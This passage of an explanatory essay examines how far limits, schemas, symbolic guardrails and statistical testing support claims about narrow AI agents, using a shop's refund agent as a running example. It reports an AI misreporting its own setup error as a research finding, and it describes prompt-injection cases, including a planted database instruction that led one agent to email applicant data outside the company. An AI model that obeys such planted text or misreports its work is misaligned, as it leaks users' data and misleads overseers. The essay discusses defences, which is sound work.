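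Private data is a similar problem. The harness gives the model only the logged-in customer's orders, so a reply can't reveal anyone else's, as long as the harness clears the model's memory between conversations. But the person typing may not be the customer. A former partner who still knows the password could ask where the last parcel went, and the agent could give out the new address without breaking any limit. The shop can count such disclosures, but it can't put a dollar limit on the harm from each one.

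Aljumaily and colleagues try to measure the harm that remains possible inside an envelope. Behind their strictest check, a model under an attacker's full control still did something unauthorised in 23% of runs, such as writing a false report or putting a deceptive link in an email it had permission to send. They note that stricter checks on requests cannot prevent such actions. They rate the average harm at only 0.69 out of 10, but the scale they chose scores each action by the tool used and ignores the content. Writing a file scores 3 whether the file contains a harmless mistake or a false safety reading. They advise operators who consider such content more serious to lower the threshold for human review.

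### Chains of assumptions

These problems show that the ceiling depends on several separate conditions, which engineers can track with assume-guarantee contracts. Each component's contract states that if A is true of what the component receives, then G will be true of what it does. Engineers can connect components when one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption.

In the shop, the login system guarantees that the person in the chat has the account's password. The harness assumes that this person is the customer, and guarantees that the model sees only that customer's orders. The payment software assumes that nothing else can pay refunds, and guarantees that they stay under $5,000 a day. The former partner's question exposes a mismatch between the first two links, because someone who has the password may not be the customer.

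*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for language-model agents. In its example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents and let them rest. Before the robot moves, a user layer checks its plan against the instructions and the rules, and rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours. An operational layer then checks the building's current state and blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way. It also limits the robot's freedom, including which tools it may use and how long it may work before a checkpoint. A functional layer acts during movement and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

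Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer could do all this, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. The argument is convincing for the robot, but it is less clear what the functional layer would do in a chat agent, which has no moving parts.

They give each layer a probability of meeting its guarantee, p_U, p_O and p_F for the user, operational and functional layers. Whatever the connections between the layers' failures, the system as a whole is safe with probability

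$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$$

The chance that at least one of the three layers fails is at most the sum of their failure chances. If the layers hold with probabilities 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999, all three hold with probability at least 0.984. At 1,000 tasks a day, that would allow up to 16 unsafe tasks on average.

The three numbers are hard to find because each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods that assume independent trials don't apply. Anyone who replaces the model also has to estimate the probabilities again. The result is therefore a weaker claim than the refund cap, which holds for any model as long as the cap's assumptions hold. Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no guarantees where engineers can get them, but they think whole systems built on language models can support only probabilistic ones. A sensible design would probably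 use both, with fixed limits wherever software can measure what is at stake, such as money, and estimated probabilities for the rest.

Neither kind of guarantee covers whether the agent does its job. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a layer could meet its safety guarantee by blocking every action. The shop's cap can likewise give a very strong guarantee that the agent pays out no more than $5,000 a day, but that guarantee holds equally for an agent that refuses every refund, one that pays the first 25 people who ask for $200, and one that reads each complaint carefully and decides correctly.

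## Does giving a model one job show how well it does that job?

The shop's refund cap applies equally to careful and careless agents, so the shop needs some other reason to believe that its agent handles complaints well. The manager might assume it does because it handles only refunds and order questions, and people expect specialists to be good at their speciality. This is often a fair inference about a human employee, because the shop has interviewed the person, rung a former employer and watched the first week's work.

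A car's operational design domain is also based on evidence, since the manufacturer has to design and test the car for the conditions in that domain before it may sell rides there. If a company added a city to its filing without this work, a passenger would learn nothing from the addition about how the car drives in that city.

When a shop writes at the top of a prompt that a general-purpose model handles refunds, the sentence may well improve the replies, but it doesn't measure how well the model handles refunds. The developer trained the model before the shop thought of using it. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, name training on diverse, nonspecific data as the main difference between language models and the machine-learning programs that clinics have used for years. A program built to find tumours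 learned from images of tumours, and its developers could measure how often it found them.

### One assessment for each use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, proposed giving general models something like a car's operational design domain. Risk combines how probable a hazard is with how severe it would be, and Khlaaf argues that both depend on how the model is used. A wrong drug dose does no harm in a crime novel but could kill someone in a clinic. A general model has so many possible uses that she calls evaluating its risk without specifying a use "intractable". She therefore recommends that assessors define the conditions of use and assess each intended use separately, even when several uses share a hazard, because its causes and consequences can differ.

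She compares this with type certification in aviation. An aviation authority approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle across all domains. So nobody needs to work out how to evaluate a model on every task before assessing it on one.

The comparison is a good reason to make assessments specific, but a specific assessment can still come out badly or lack evidence. An aircraft design earns its certificate because engineers can show how that design behaves. Khlaaf's own paper explains that this is harder for a model because many of the methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical verification and comprehensive testing, do not carry over. The design of a machine-learning model, she writes, "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn".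 So even if the shop designs a harness for refunds, it can't design how well the model judges a complaint.

In Khlaaf's scheme, assessors start with the domain and use it to decide where to look. Her list covers the application, the people involved, the routes by which data enters and leaves the system, the assets at stake, and protected characteristics such as age, disability and language. This is broader than an operating envelope. The refund agent's three tools and $200 limit don't concern language, but an assessor working through her list would check whether the agent turns down customers more often when they write in broken English.

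### Intended use in law

Medical-device law already works this way. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer of a program that detects lung cancer has to state what the program is for. The statement could include the types and stages of cancer, the doctors who will use the program and the training they need, the setting, and the patient groups the manufacturer tested it on. The manufacturer then estimates the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduces them as far as possible, and keeps monitoring after the sale.

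The EU AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk AI systems. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's legal duties. Under both laws, a company that states a purpose must produce evidence, and the statement itself doesn't count as evidence.

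Even a device that has cleared this kind of process may have less evidence behind it than a patient would assume. According to The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*, researchers found that manufacturers had tested only three of 1,357 AI devices registered in the United States to see whether they improve patients' health. A device can reach the American market by being substantially equivalent to one already sold there. The lack of testing doesn't show that the other 1,354 work badly, since a program can detect tumours accurately even if no one has checked whether its patients live longer.

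A system's stated purpose can also leave out what people do with it. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly uses general chatbots for clinical decisions, although their makers say nobody should. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues that regulators should treat a model that provides therapy-like functions as a medical device.

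### A lung-cancer tool that drifts

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) works through an imaginary case in which a manufacturer states a narrow use for a language model. The tool is meant to help with referrals for suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85 who show common symptoms, and its stated use excludes emergency care. A general practitioner uploads a patient's records and chest X-ray and types questions during the consultation.

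One doctor asks the tool for a report on signs of lung cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, given the patient's notes. The model answers this too, distinguishing cancer from an abscess and from empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. Changing only the wording of the question has extended the tool to patients with any kind of lung disease, a use that the manufacturer never assessed.

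Software could enforce some of the tool's limits. It could read the patient's age from the record and check that the user is a doctor at a registered practice. Checking whether a question is about lung cancer is harder, particularly since a doctor who suspects cancer has good reason to ask what else the shadow might be.

Onitiu and colleagues also describe how attempts to reduce risk can widen the tool's use. Suppose the model reads a patient's notes, adds symptoms of pneumonia that the notes don't mention, and suggests empyema. The manufacturer can train it further on human ratings of its answers, and raters can mark down obvious falsehoods. But the invented symptoms are real signs of pneumonia, and they are wrong only because this patient doesn't have them. Training on more examples about empyema might improve the tool's reasoning slightly, but the model would still invent symptoms, and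 the manufacturer would have made the tool better at a job outside its stated use.

Their worry that the tool might learn new diseases from the patients it sees is less convincing. A language model can use whatever is in the current prompt, but it doesn't normally keep learning after release unless its developer trains it again. A manufacturer can choose not to retrain the model, but it can't easily stop doctors from asking new questions.

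Their remedy is to reverse the order of the work, which they call "backward-walking". Current practice starts from the intended use and moves forward to its risks. They would have the manufacturer start with a type of language task, such as answering questions, find out what the model can do within it, and work back to the uses that the findings support. Along the way, it would have to settle:

- which questions the tool is for, how doctors should phrase them, and in which situations it meets a real clinical need;
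- which risks further training reduces, which remain, and for which tasks the remaining ones are acceptable;
- how to watch for errors, such as invented symptoms, that no amount of preparation removes.

So the manufacturer might learn that the tool makes up more information when the notes are incomplete, and write that into its instructions. The intended use would then be based on evidence, much as a car's operating domain is. Onitiu and colleagues present this as a supplement to the existing rules. This approach also needs information from further up the supply chain, because a manufacturer that builds on another company's model may know little about how that company made it.

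In *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, a commentary on the proposal, Smith and Price (2025) reply that the problem is older than AI. Doctors already prescribe drugs and use devices "off label", for purposes the manufacturer never declared, and regulators have long argued over where their authority ends and a doctor's judgement begins. Smith and Price accept that language models can do more things than earlier devices, and that their open-ended conversations blur the line between what a device can do and what it is for. But they think asking manufacturers to predict so many uses in advance could make the rules "unworkable". They argue that much of the monitoring may fall to hospitals and other health systems, which see how doctors use the tool.

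Smith and Price seem right about the burden, since a search through everything a model can do has no obvious end. The comparison with off-label prescribing is weaker. A doctor can check a drug's approved uses and see that a prescription is off label, but a doctor who asks a model about an abscess gets the same kind of fluent answer as one who asks about cancer, with no sign that the manufacturer tested only one of those uses.

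### Telling the model to stay within its job

A manufacturer could try to keep a model within its limits by writing them into the model's instructions. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether a prompt could stop OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from acting like regulated medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate all software that advises clinicians. It counts a program as a medical device if, for example, the program gives a specific directive on diagnosis or treatment, gives advice in an emergency, or doesn't let clinicians review the basis for its advice.

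An earlier version of the study, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), reports the method and rates. The prompt told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorisation. The model was allowed to support a health professional with information and recommendations, but not to replace or direct the professional's judgement. The prompt's example of a breach was a specific diagnostic or treatment directive, especially in a severe acute illness.

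The researchers wrote one scenario each for cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, they first asked the model for advice on preventive care. They then described an emergency (respectively, a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose). Finally, to try to push the model into breaking the rules, they sent a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, so each model gave 25 replies to each kind of request.

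| Request | GPT-4 replies that broke the rules | Llama-3 replies that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 36% |

The zero rates for preventive care leave out four replies in which Llama-3 began to give device-like advice before a refusal replaced the text on the screen, which suggests that a separate filter caught it. The researchers intended the intern's plea to raise the rates, but it did not, though the models were already breaking the rules often without it. In the published study, the models still gave device-like advice when the researchers also gave them one or several examples of acceptable replies. Weissman told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that it is very hard to keep a language model to a single approved use.

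Both models date from May 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The rule was also strange to follow during a cardiac arrest, when most people would prefer the advice. Still, a hospital that used the prompt to limit the software's actions would have relied on an instruction that failed in at least half of the emergencies.

The study is weaker evidence on whether the advice was good. Weissman and colleagues judged all of it clinically appropriate, though some, like placing an intravenous line, was suitable only for trained staff. That seems inconsistent with their own summary of the replies, which lists aspirin as Llama-3's recommendation for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. The summary may contain a mistake. Either way, a model can give excellent or bad advice whether or not it keeps to its job description,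 so an organisation has to check the quality of the advice separately.

### Good at one task, poor at the next

Judging a current model's skill at one task from its skill at a neighbouring one is risky, though this often works with people, since someone who edits contracts well can probably summarise them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Both are technical jobs at the same company, and a manager might give both to one "engineering agent" with one set of permissions.

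Longer tasks were harder, but a task's length mattered less than its type. In October the agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 54 between the two jobs. The rates had risen quickly from 23% and 13% in March, so any particular figure will soon be out of date. The comparison between the two jobs also isn't controlled, because the tasks that researchers hand over in one area may be harder than those in another.

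In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models its staff's regular tasks and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. When asked to design a graphic from many examples of Epoch's style, the same model produced a cluttered graph with too much information. An agent doing either job could be called a "chart-making agent" and have the same data and drawing tools.

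OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. An envelope that restricted it to running experiments and writing up results would have allowed all of this.

In Epoch's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of general capabilities. The leaders in the earlier round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues write that the models' work on every task would have been rejected or revised if a person had submitted it.

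An agent's success rate can also change within a single job, because it handles some tasks better than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of the refund agent's 1,000 daily conversations are simple and it gets 99% of them right, while the other 100 are disputes about who broke an item and it gets 60% of those right. It makes 49 mistakes a day and is right about 95% of the time. After Christmas, its title, tools and refund limits are the same, but 400 of the 1,000 conversations are disputes. The agent now makes 166 mistakes a day, and its success rate drops to 83%.

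### What testers gain from a narrow job

The best defence of the narrow job is Khlaaf's point that it makes testing possible, and this holds for the shop. Testers who know that the agent can only look up orders, pay refunds and write to one customer don't need to examine its legal drafting or programming. They can list the main ways it could do the job badly: paying someone who is owed nothing, refusing someone who is owed money, or misstating the returns policy. They can compare its decisions on old complaints with those of the experienced staff who settled them. They can also count simple cases and disputes separately, and sample enough of each.

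A good result would support the claim that this model, in this harness, competently handles complaints like the ones in the sample, and the shop could fairly tell its customers so. How many complaints the testers would need is a separate statistical problem, but without the narrow job they would not know which complaints to collect.

The envelope helps less with inputs, because it limits the agent's actions but not what customers can write. A manufacturer can exclude snow from a self-driving car's envelope because the car can detect snow and stop, but the refund agent has no comparable way to detect messages outside its job. Someone scalded by a leaking kettle might ask for a refund and, in the same message, whether to put ice on the burn. The agent needs only the reply box to answer, so the envelope allows it to give medical advice, which testing on refund disputes would not cover. The shop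 could test how the agent answers such messages or have it pass them to a person, but only if someone had anticipated them.

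## Can fixed forms and typed outputs restore a claim about competence?

The refund agent is hard to test because customers can write anything and the agent can reply with anything. The shop could narrow the range of replies by making the agent record each decision on a form, with a verdict, an amount and a reason that it picks from lists. Engineers call such a form a fixed schema, meaning a predefined structure that a model's output must fit.

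### How software keeps a model to a form

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Constrained decoding adds a check before the pick. A program compares the text so far with the schema, works out which tokens could come next without violating it, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to one.

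Suppose the agent has reached the verdict field, where the allowed values are "approve", "refuse" and "refer", which hands the case to staff. With invented numbers, the model gives these 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and spreads the other 0.2 over openings such as "Sorry" that don't belong in the field. The program removes that 0.2 and divides the rest by 0.8, so the three verdicts end up at 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rule as

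$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}$$

where P(s_t) is the model's own probability for a token at step t, V_C is the set of tokens that the schema allows there, and Z_t is their total probability (0.8 in the example).

A schema that software applies in this way is an enforced limit, because it holds regardless of what the model would otherwise have written. OpenAI began offering the technique to developers in 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that in the company's tests of complicated schemas, its new model matched the schema every time, while an older model without the feature did so less than 40% of the time. The guarantee does not hold if the model refuses the request or the response stops before the form is complete, and the shop's software would have to handle both cases.

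### Well formed, permitted, correct

A schema guarantees that a decision is well formed, but not that it follows the shop's rules. The shop's software can enforce those rules, but a decision that follows all of them can still be wrong.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested a model small enough to run on a phone on 200 requests to schedule a meeting. When the prompt only described the form, every output fitted it and 91.5% were right. With constrained decoding, every output still fitted the form, but only 48% were right. Almost all the errors were in the meeting's length. For example, one request was for 30 minutes with Leo, and the model booked 180 minutes. A calendar would accept that entry, and few offices have a rule that would reject it. Larger models make far fewer such mistakes, but those mistakes look just as valid.

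Rules can cut the possible outputs of the shop's form to a list short enough for staff to check. Suppose the form offers three verdicts, five amounts ($0 and bands up to $50, $100, $150 and $200) and eight reasons, which makes 120 possible outputs. An approval should pay something, while a refusal or a referral should pay nothing, so only six of the fifteen pairs of verdict and amount are valid. With eight reasons each, that leaves 48 outputs. Unlike free-text replies, these can all be read in a few minutes, and staff can remove any that make no sense, such as an approval because the return period has ended.

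A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked base, and the agent outputs a refusal, a $0 refund and the reason "customer damaged the item". The permitted list has to include that output because some customers do damage items themselves. If the courier cracked this kettle, the decision is wrong and no rule will detect the error.

Rules can catch a wrong decision when the shop's records contain the relevant fact. The records show that the customer paid $45, so the software can fill in the amount itself. They also include the delivery date, so the software can reject a false claim that the return period has ended. Each such check prevents one more kind of model error. But the model must still judge who cracked the base, because the records don't show that.

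### Fixing the inputs too

The shop could replace the customer's message with a form as well. The customer would choose one of 10 products, 12 complaints, 5 price ranges and 4 periods since delivery, which makes 2,400 possible cases. An experienced employee could decide them all in 40 hours at one case a minute, and the shop could then compare those decisions with the agent's. If they all matched, and the shop had set the model to always give the same output for the same input, the shop would have a better claim to competence than any car maker has, because it would have tested every case.

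It would also have no further use for the model, because the staff's answers already form a lookup table of 2,400 rows that costs almost nothing to run. A model would save work if the form had millions of cases, but then staff could not check them all.

The table gives the same decision to a customer who dropped a kettle and one who received it cracked if both tick "arrived damaged". The form has no place for evidence that might separate them, such as a photo or an account of the unpacking. If the shop adds a text box for just 20 letters and spaces, customers can fill it in about 4 × 10²⁸ ways. There are still only 120 possible outputs, so the shop can check what it permits, but it can no longer test every input.

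As a compromise, the shop can use the model only to read messages. The model sorts each message into one of the 12 complaint types, the product, price and date come from the shop's records, and the table determines the outcome. The shop still has to find out how often the model picks the right type, which it can do by having staff mark the model's choices on real messages as right or wrong. This narrower question is easier to answer, much as a micro-ODD makes a car's guard easier to build.

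### Rules that code can enforce

Few companies could reduce their work to 120 outputs, so it matters how many of an ordinary agent's rules can be enforced by software. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, examined this for "symbolic guardrails", which are checks in conventional code rather than a second AI model that judges the first.

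The researchers first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents, and found that 85% did not state any rule precise enough to verify. Five benchmarks gave general rules of this kind for an agent, and all five covered agents with a fixed job and few tools. The researchers then took the existing rules for an airline's customer-service agent and an in-car voice assistant. A third benchmark, for an assistant that handles medical records, had no rules, so they used AI models to write a set. Code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 rules about the agents' behaviour, nearly all with simple checks. For example, the airline's agent must not cancel a flight that has already departed, and the cancellation tool can look up whether it has.

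Finally, they put the full rules in the prompt and ran the agents with and without the checks. Without the checks, the software only recorded what it would have blocked.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke a rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
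| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run broke any of these rules, which follows from the design. More surprisingly, the checks didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and often finds a permitted way to finish. The gains for the in-car and medical agents are statistically significant. The airline agent's gains could be due to chance, since there were only 50 airline tasks.

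Typed inputs reduced rule-breaking even without the checks. The medical agent broke a rule in 39% of runs when it had to compose its own database requests, and in 23% when it had eight tools with defined inputs. But it completed slightly fewer tasks with the tools, 59% compared with 64%.

The last column of the table, which matters most for competence, shows that GPT-5 still failed about three tasks in ten behind checks it could not break. The rules that code could not enforce also tended to be about doing the job well: don't invent information, keep a suitable tone, follow the procedure in order, use common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and software can't easily tell what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues note that a developer could make this rule enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer types the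 word "compensation", but then customers who ask for "some money back" would get nothing.

### Keeping outside text from choosing the actions

A check on each action may pass an action that an attacker chose, if the agent is allowed to take it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes restricting how an agent is built. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six designs that achieve this to different degrees.

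| Design | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from prepared actions and never sees their results | Requests that the developers did not foresee fail |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The model can't change its plan, and the data can still alter, say, the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task must split into independent pieces |
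| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without reading outside data, and another reads the data without tools | An attacker can still shape the text that the reading model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any outside data arrives, and the program then runs on the data | The data can still alter the contents of permitted actions |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't take up details from the message |

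The refund agent's most likely attacker is the customer, and the agent plans from the customer's message, so fixing the plan early does not protect against a dishonest message. In a case study of a furniture shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can get past a filter that rejects messages on other subjects by putting a furniture question and an unrelated one in the same message. A stricter version compares each message with a list of requests that a genuine customer might make and runs the one it matches, but an honest customer with an unusual problem would then get no help.

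The fifth design has a full implementation called CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, processes emails, web pages and other outside text. A special interpreter runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, the interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels against the developer's policies before each tool call. If a user asks CaMeL to email today's schedule to a manager, an instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a second email, but it could still change the wording of the first. A policy could also block an email that would send private data to someone not entitled to it.

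Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks on one benchmark with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss on 112 industrial maintenance tasks where one agent delegates work to four others. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

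They also found that the guarantee for one agent did not extend to several. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their programs. But the agent in charge pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words and also sent the email. A new version of CaMeL passes such data between agents through a separate channel that the planning model never sees. On a benchmark of planted instructions, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and zero with the new version. The new version lowered the two strongest models' task success by less than one further point. The interpreter can still miss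 some indirect ways in which untrusted data affects a value, so the software falls slightly short of the theoretical guarantee.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to commit to a program before it saw any data, and the data then required a step the program lacked. In other cases, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a nearby machine or period, and the program used it. The data had the expected type and no attacker was involved, but the answer described the wrong machine or period.

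### Does the form make the model worse?

Ray's calendar test raises the possibility that a form harms the model's judgement. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute by reporting that several models of the time reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, a common format for structured data. One cause was that, on a puzzle about the last letters of words, GPT-3.5's JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer without working it out. On classification tasks, where the answer comes from a list, models did about as well in the enforced format as in free text, and sometimes better.

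*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.

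Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the loss from a fixed form depends on how close a model is to its limit. On hard competition mathematics, a long JSON form made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored about 89% either way, but it cut Claude Haiku 4.5 from 89% to 53%, largely because the form used up the space allowed for the output. GPT-4o-mini fell by 28 points, even with four times the space. Opus 4.7 also fell, from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder contest, though that is a difference of seven problems in 133. Agents act through tool calls, and forcing GPT-4o-mini to answer with one straight away cut its accuracy from 60% to 10%, because it skipped the reasoning. The two models that lost the most accuracy recovered at least four-fifths of it when they could reason in ordinary text before filling in the form.

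In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested a range of open models with and without format enforcement, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. Enforcement matched or improved accuracy. They also prove that enforcement can't lower the probability of the right answer once the model has finished reasoning and only has to write its answer. Removing disallowed tokens divides that probability by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is at most 1. In the verdict example, the probability of the right answer, "approve", rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

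The proof assumes that the schema admits the right answer as the model would write it. If the form lacked "refer", the agent would have to approve or refuse even when neither was justified. A schema that requires a certain order of fields can also exclude correct entries that the model would have written in another order, which may explain Ray's result. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer in an unreadable format as wrong. This is reasonable when software has to read the answer, but it favours enforcement.

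The evidence now suggests that fixed forms lower the performance of strong models only slightly, provided the models reason before filling in the form. The benefit is also limited, because constrained decoding removes answers that make no sense on the form but doesn't change the model's relative preference among the rest. In the same example, "refuse" rises from 0.2 to 0.25, but "approve" rises in proportion and is still two and a half times as likely.

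### Promising an error rate

So the shop still needs to know how often the model sorts complaints correctly. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to give a guarantee about new ones. Suppose staff have sorted 99 old messages into the 12 complaint types. The shop gives each message a score for how badly the correct type fits the model's output, for instance one minus the probability the model assigned to that type. It ranks the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold. For a new message, the software keeps every complaint type whose score is no higher than the threshold, which may leave one type, several or none.

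If the new message comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct type is among those kept. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

$$\Pr(\text{the kept types include the correct one}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This holds for any model, however bad. A worse model just leaves more types on the list.

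The shop could use the table to decide whenever only one type remains and send all other messages to staff. The guarantee doesn't fully cover this arrangement, because it allows 100 errors in 1,000 messages. If 700 messages leave a single type and all the errors fall among them, the shop will decide 14% of those cases on the wrong complaint. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with an earlier method, which limits the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. If that limit is 5% and the model answers only half the questions, one answer in ten may be wrong. The paper aims instead to limit the error rate among the answers the model gives.

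Any such promise requires the model to decline some cases. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte. If a model's error rate is μ and the shop wants at most α, a method that assumes nothing about the distribution of cases must decline at least a fraction (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them. Suppose the agent gets 40 in 100 disputes wrong and the shop will accept 5%. The agent must then decline at least 37 disputes and send them to staff. Declining only 37 is enough if the agent would have got all of them wrong, which leaves 3 errors in the other 63. A real method would also send staff some disputes that the agent had right.

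The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new message could just as well have been any of the old ones. The extra disputes after Christmas break this assumption. If the correct type is missing for 7% of simple complaints and 37% of disputes, the error rate is the promised 10% when one message in ten is a dispute, but 19% when four in ten are.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly uses held-out examples to set its thresholds for answering or declining, but does not claim a conformal guarantee when the data change. The shop's customers may also change their messages on purpose once they learn that a particular phrase earns a refund. Staff could restore the guarantee by sorting a fresh random sample every week and resetting the threshold, as long as next week's messages resemble this week's.

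## Can testing before release cover what an agent will meet?

Staff can grade a random sample of the refund agent's decisions to estimate how often it gets ordinary complaints wrong. If it errs in about 5% of conversations, grading 1,800 of them is enough to estimate that rate to within about a percentage point. The failures that would worry the shop most, such as giving a customer's new address to a former partner or giving harmful advice to someone with a burn, are much rarer, and a sample of 1,800 may well contain none of them.

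### More messages than anyone can test

A customer who writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can produce 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible sequences. Most are nonsense, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ messages would remain. A computer that had tested a billion messages a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. The shop can therefore test only a sample of free-text messages, though it could test every way of filling in a short form.

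Engineers can often fill the gaps between tests by reasoning from one case to its neighbours. If a bridge holds 20 tonnes, it will hold 19. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this doesn't work for software, because software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. They were writing about conventional programs, but language models have the same problem, since a small change of wording can change the reply. A test therefore supports a claim about real conversations only if the test conversations resemble the real ones.

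### The rule of three

Suppose testers draw n conversations at random from real use and the agent has no serious failure in any of them. If its true failure rate is p, and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out any rate that would have made a clean run very unlikely. If they take 5% as very unlikely, the highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

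$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure, and for one in a million it needs about 3 million.

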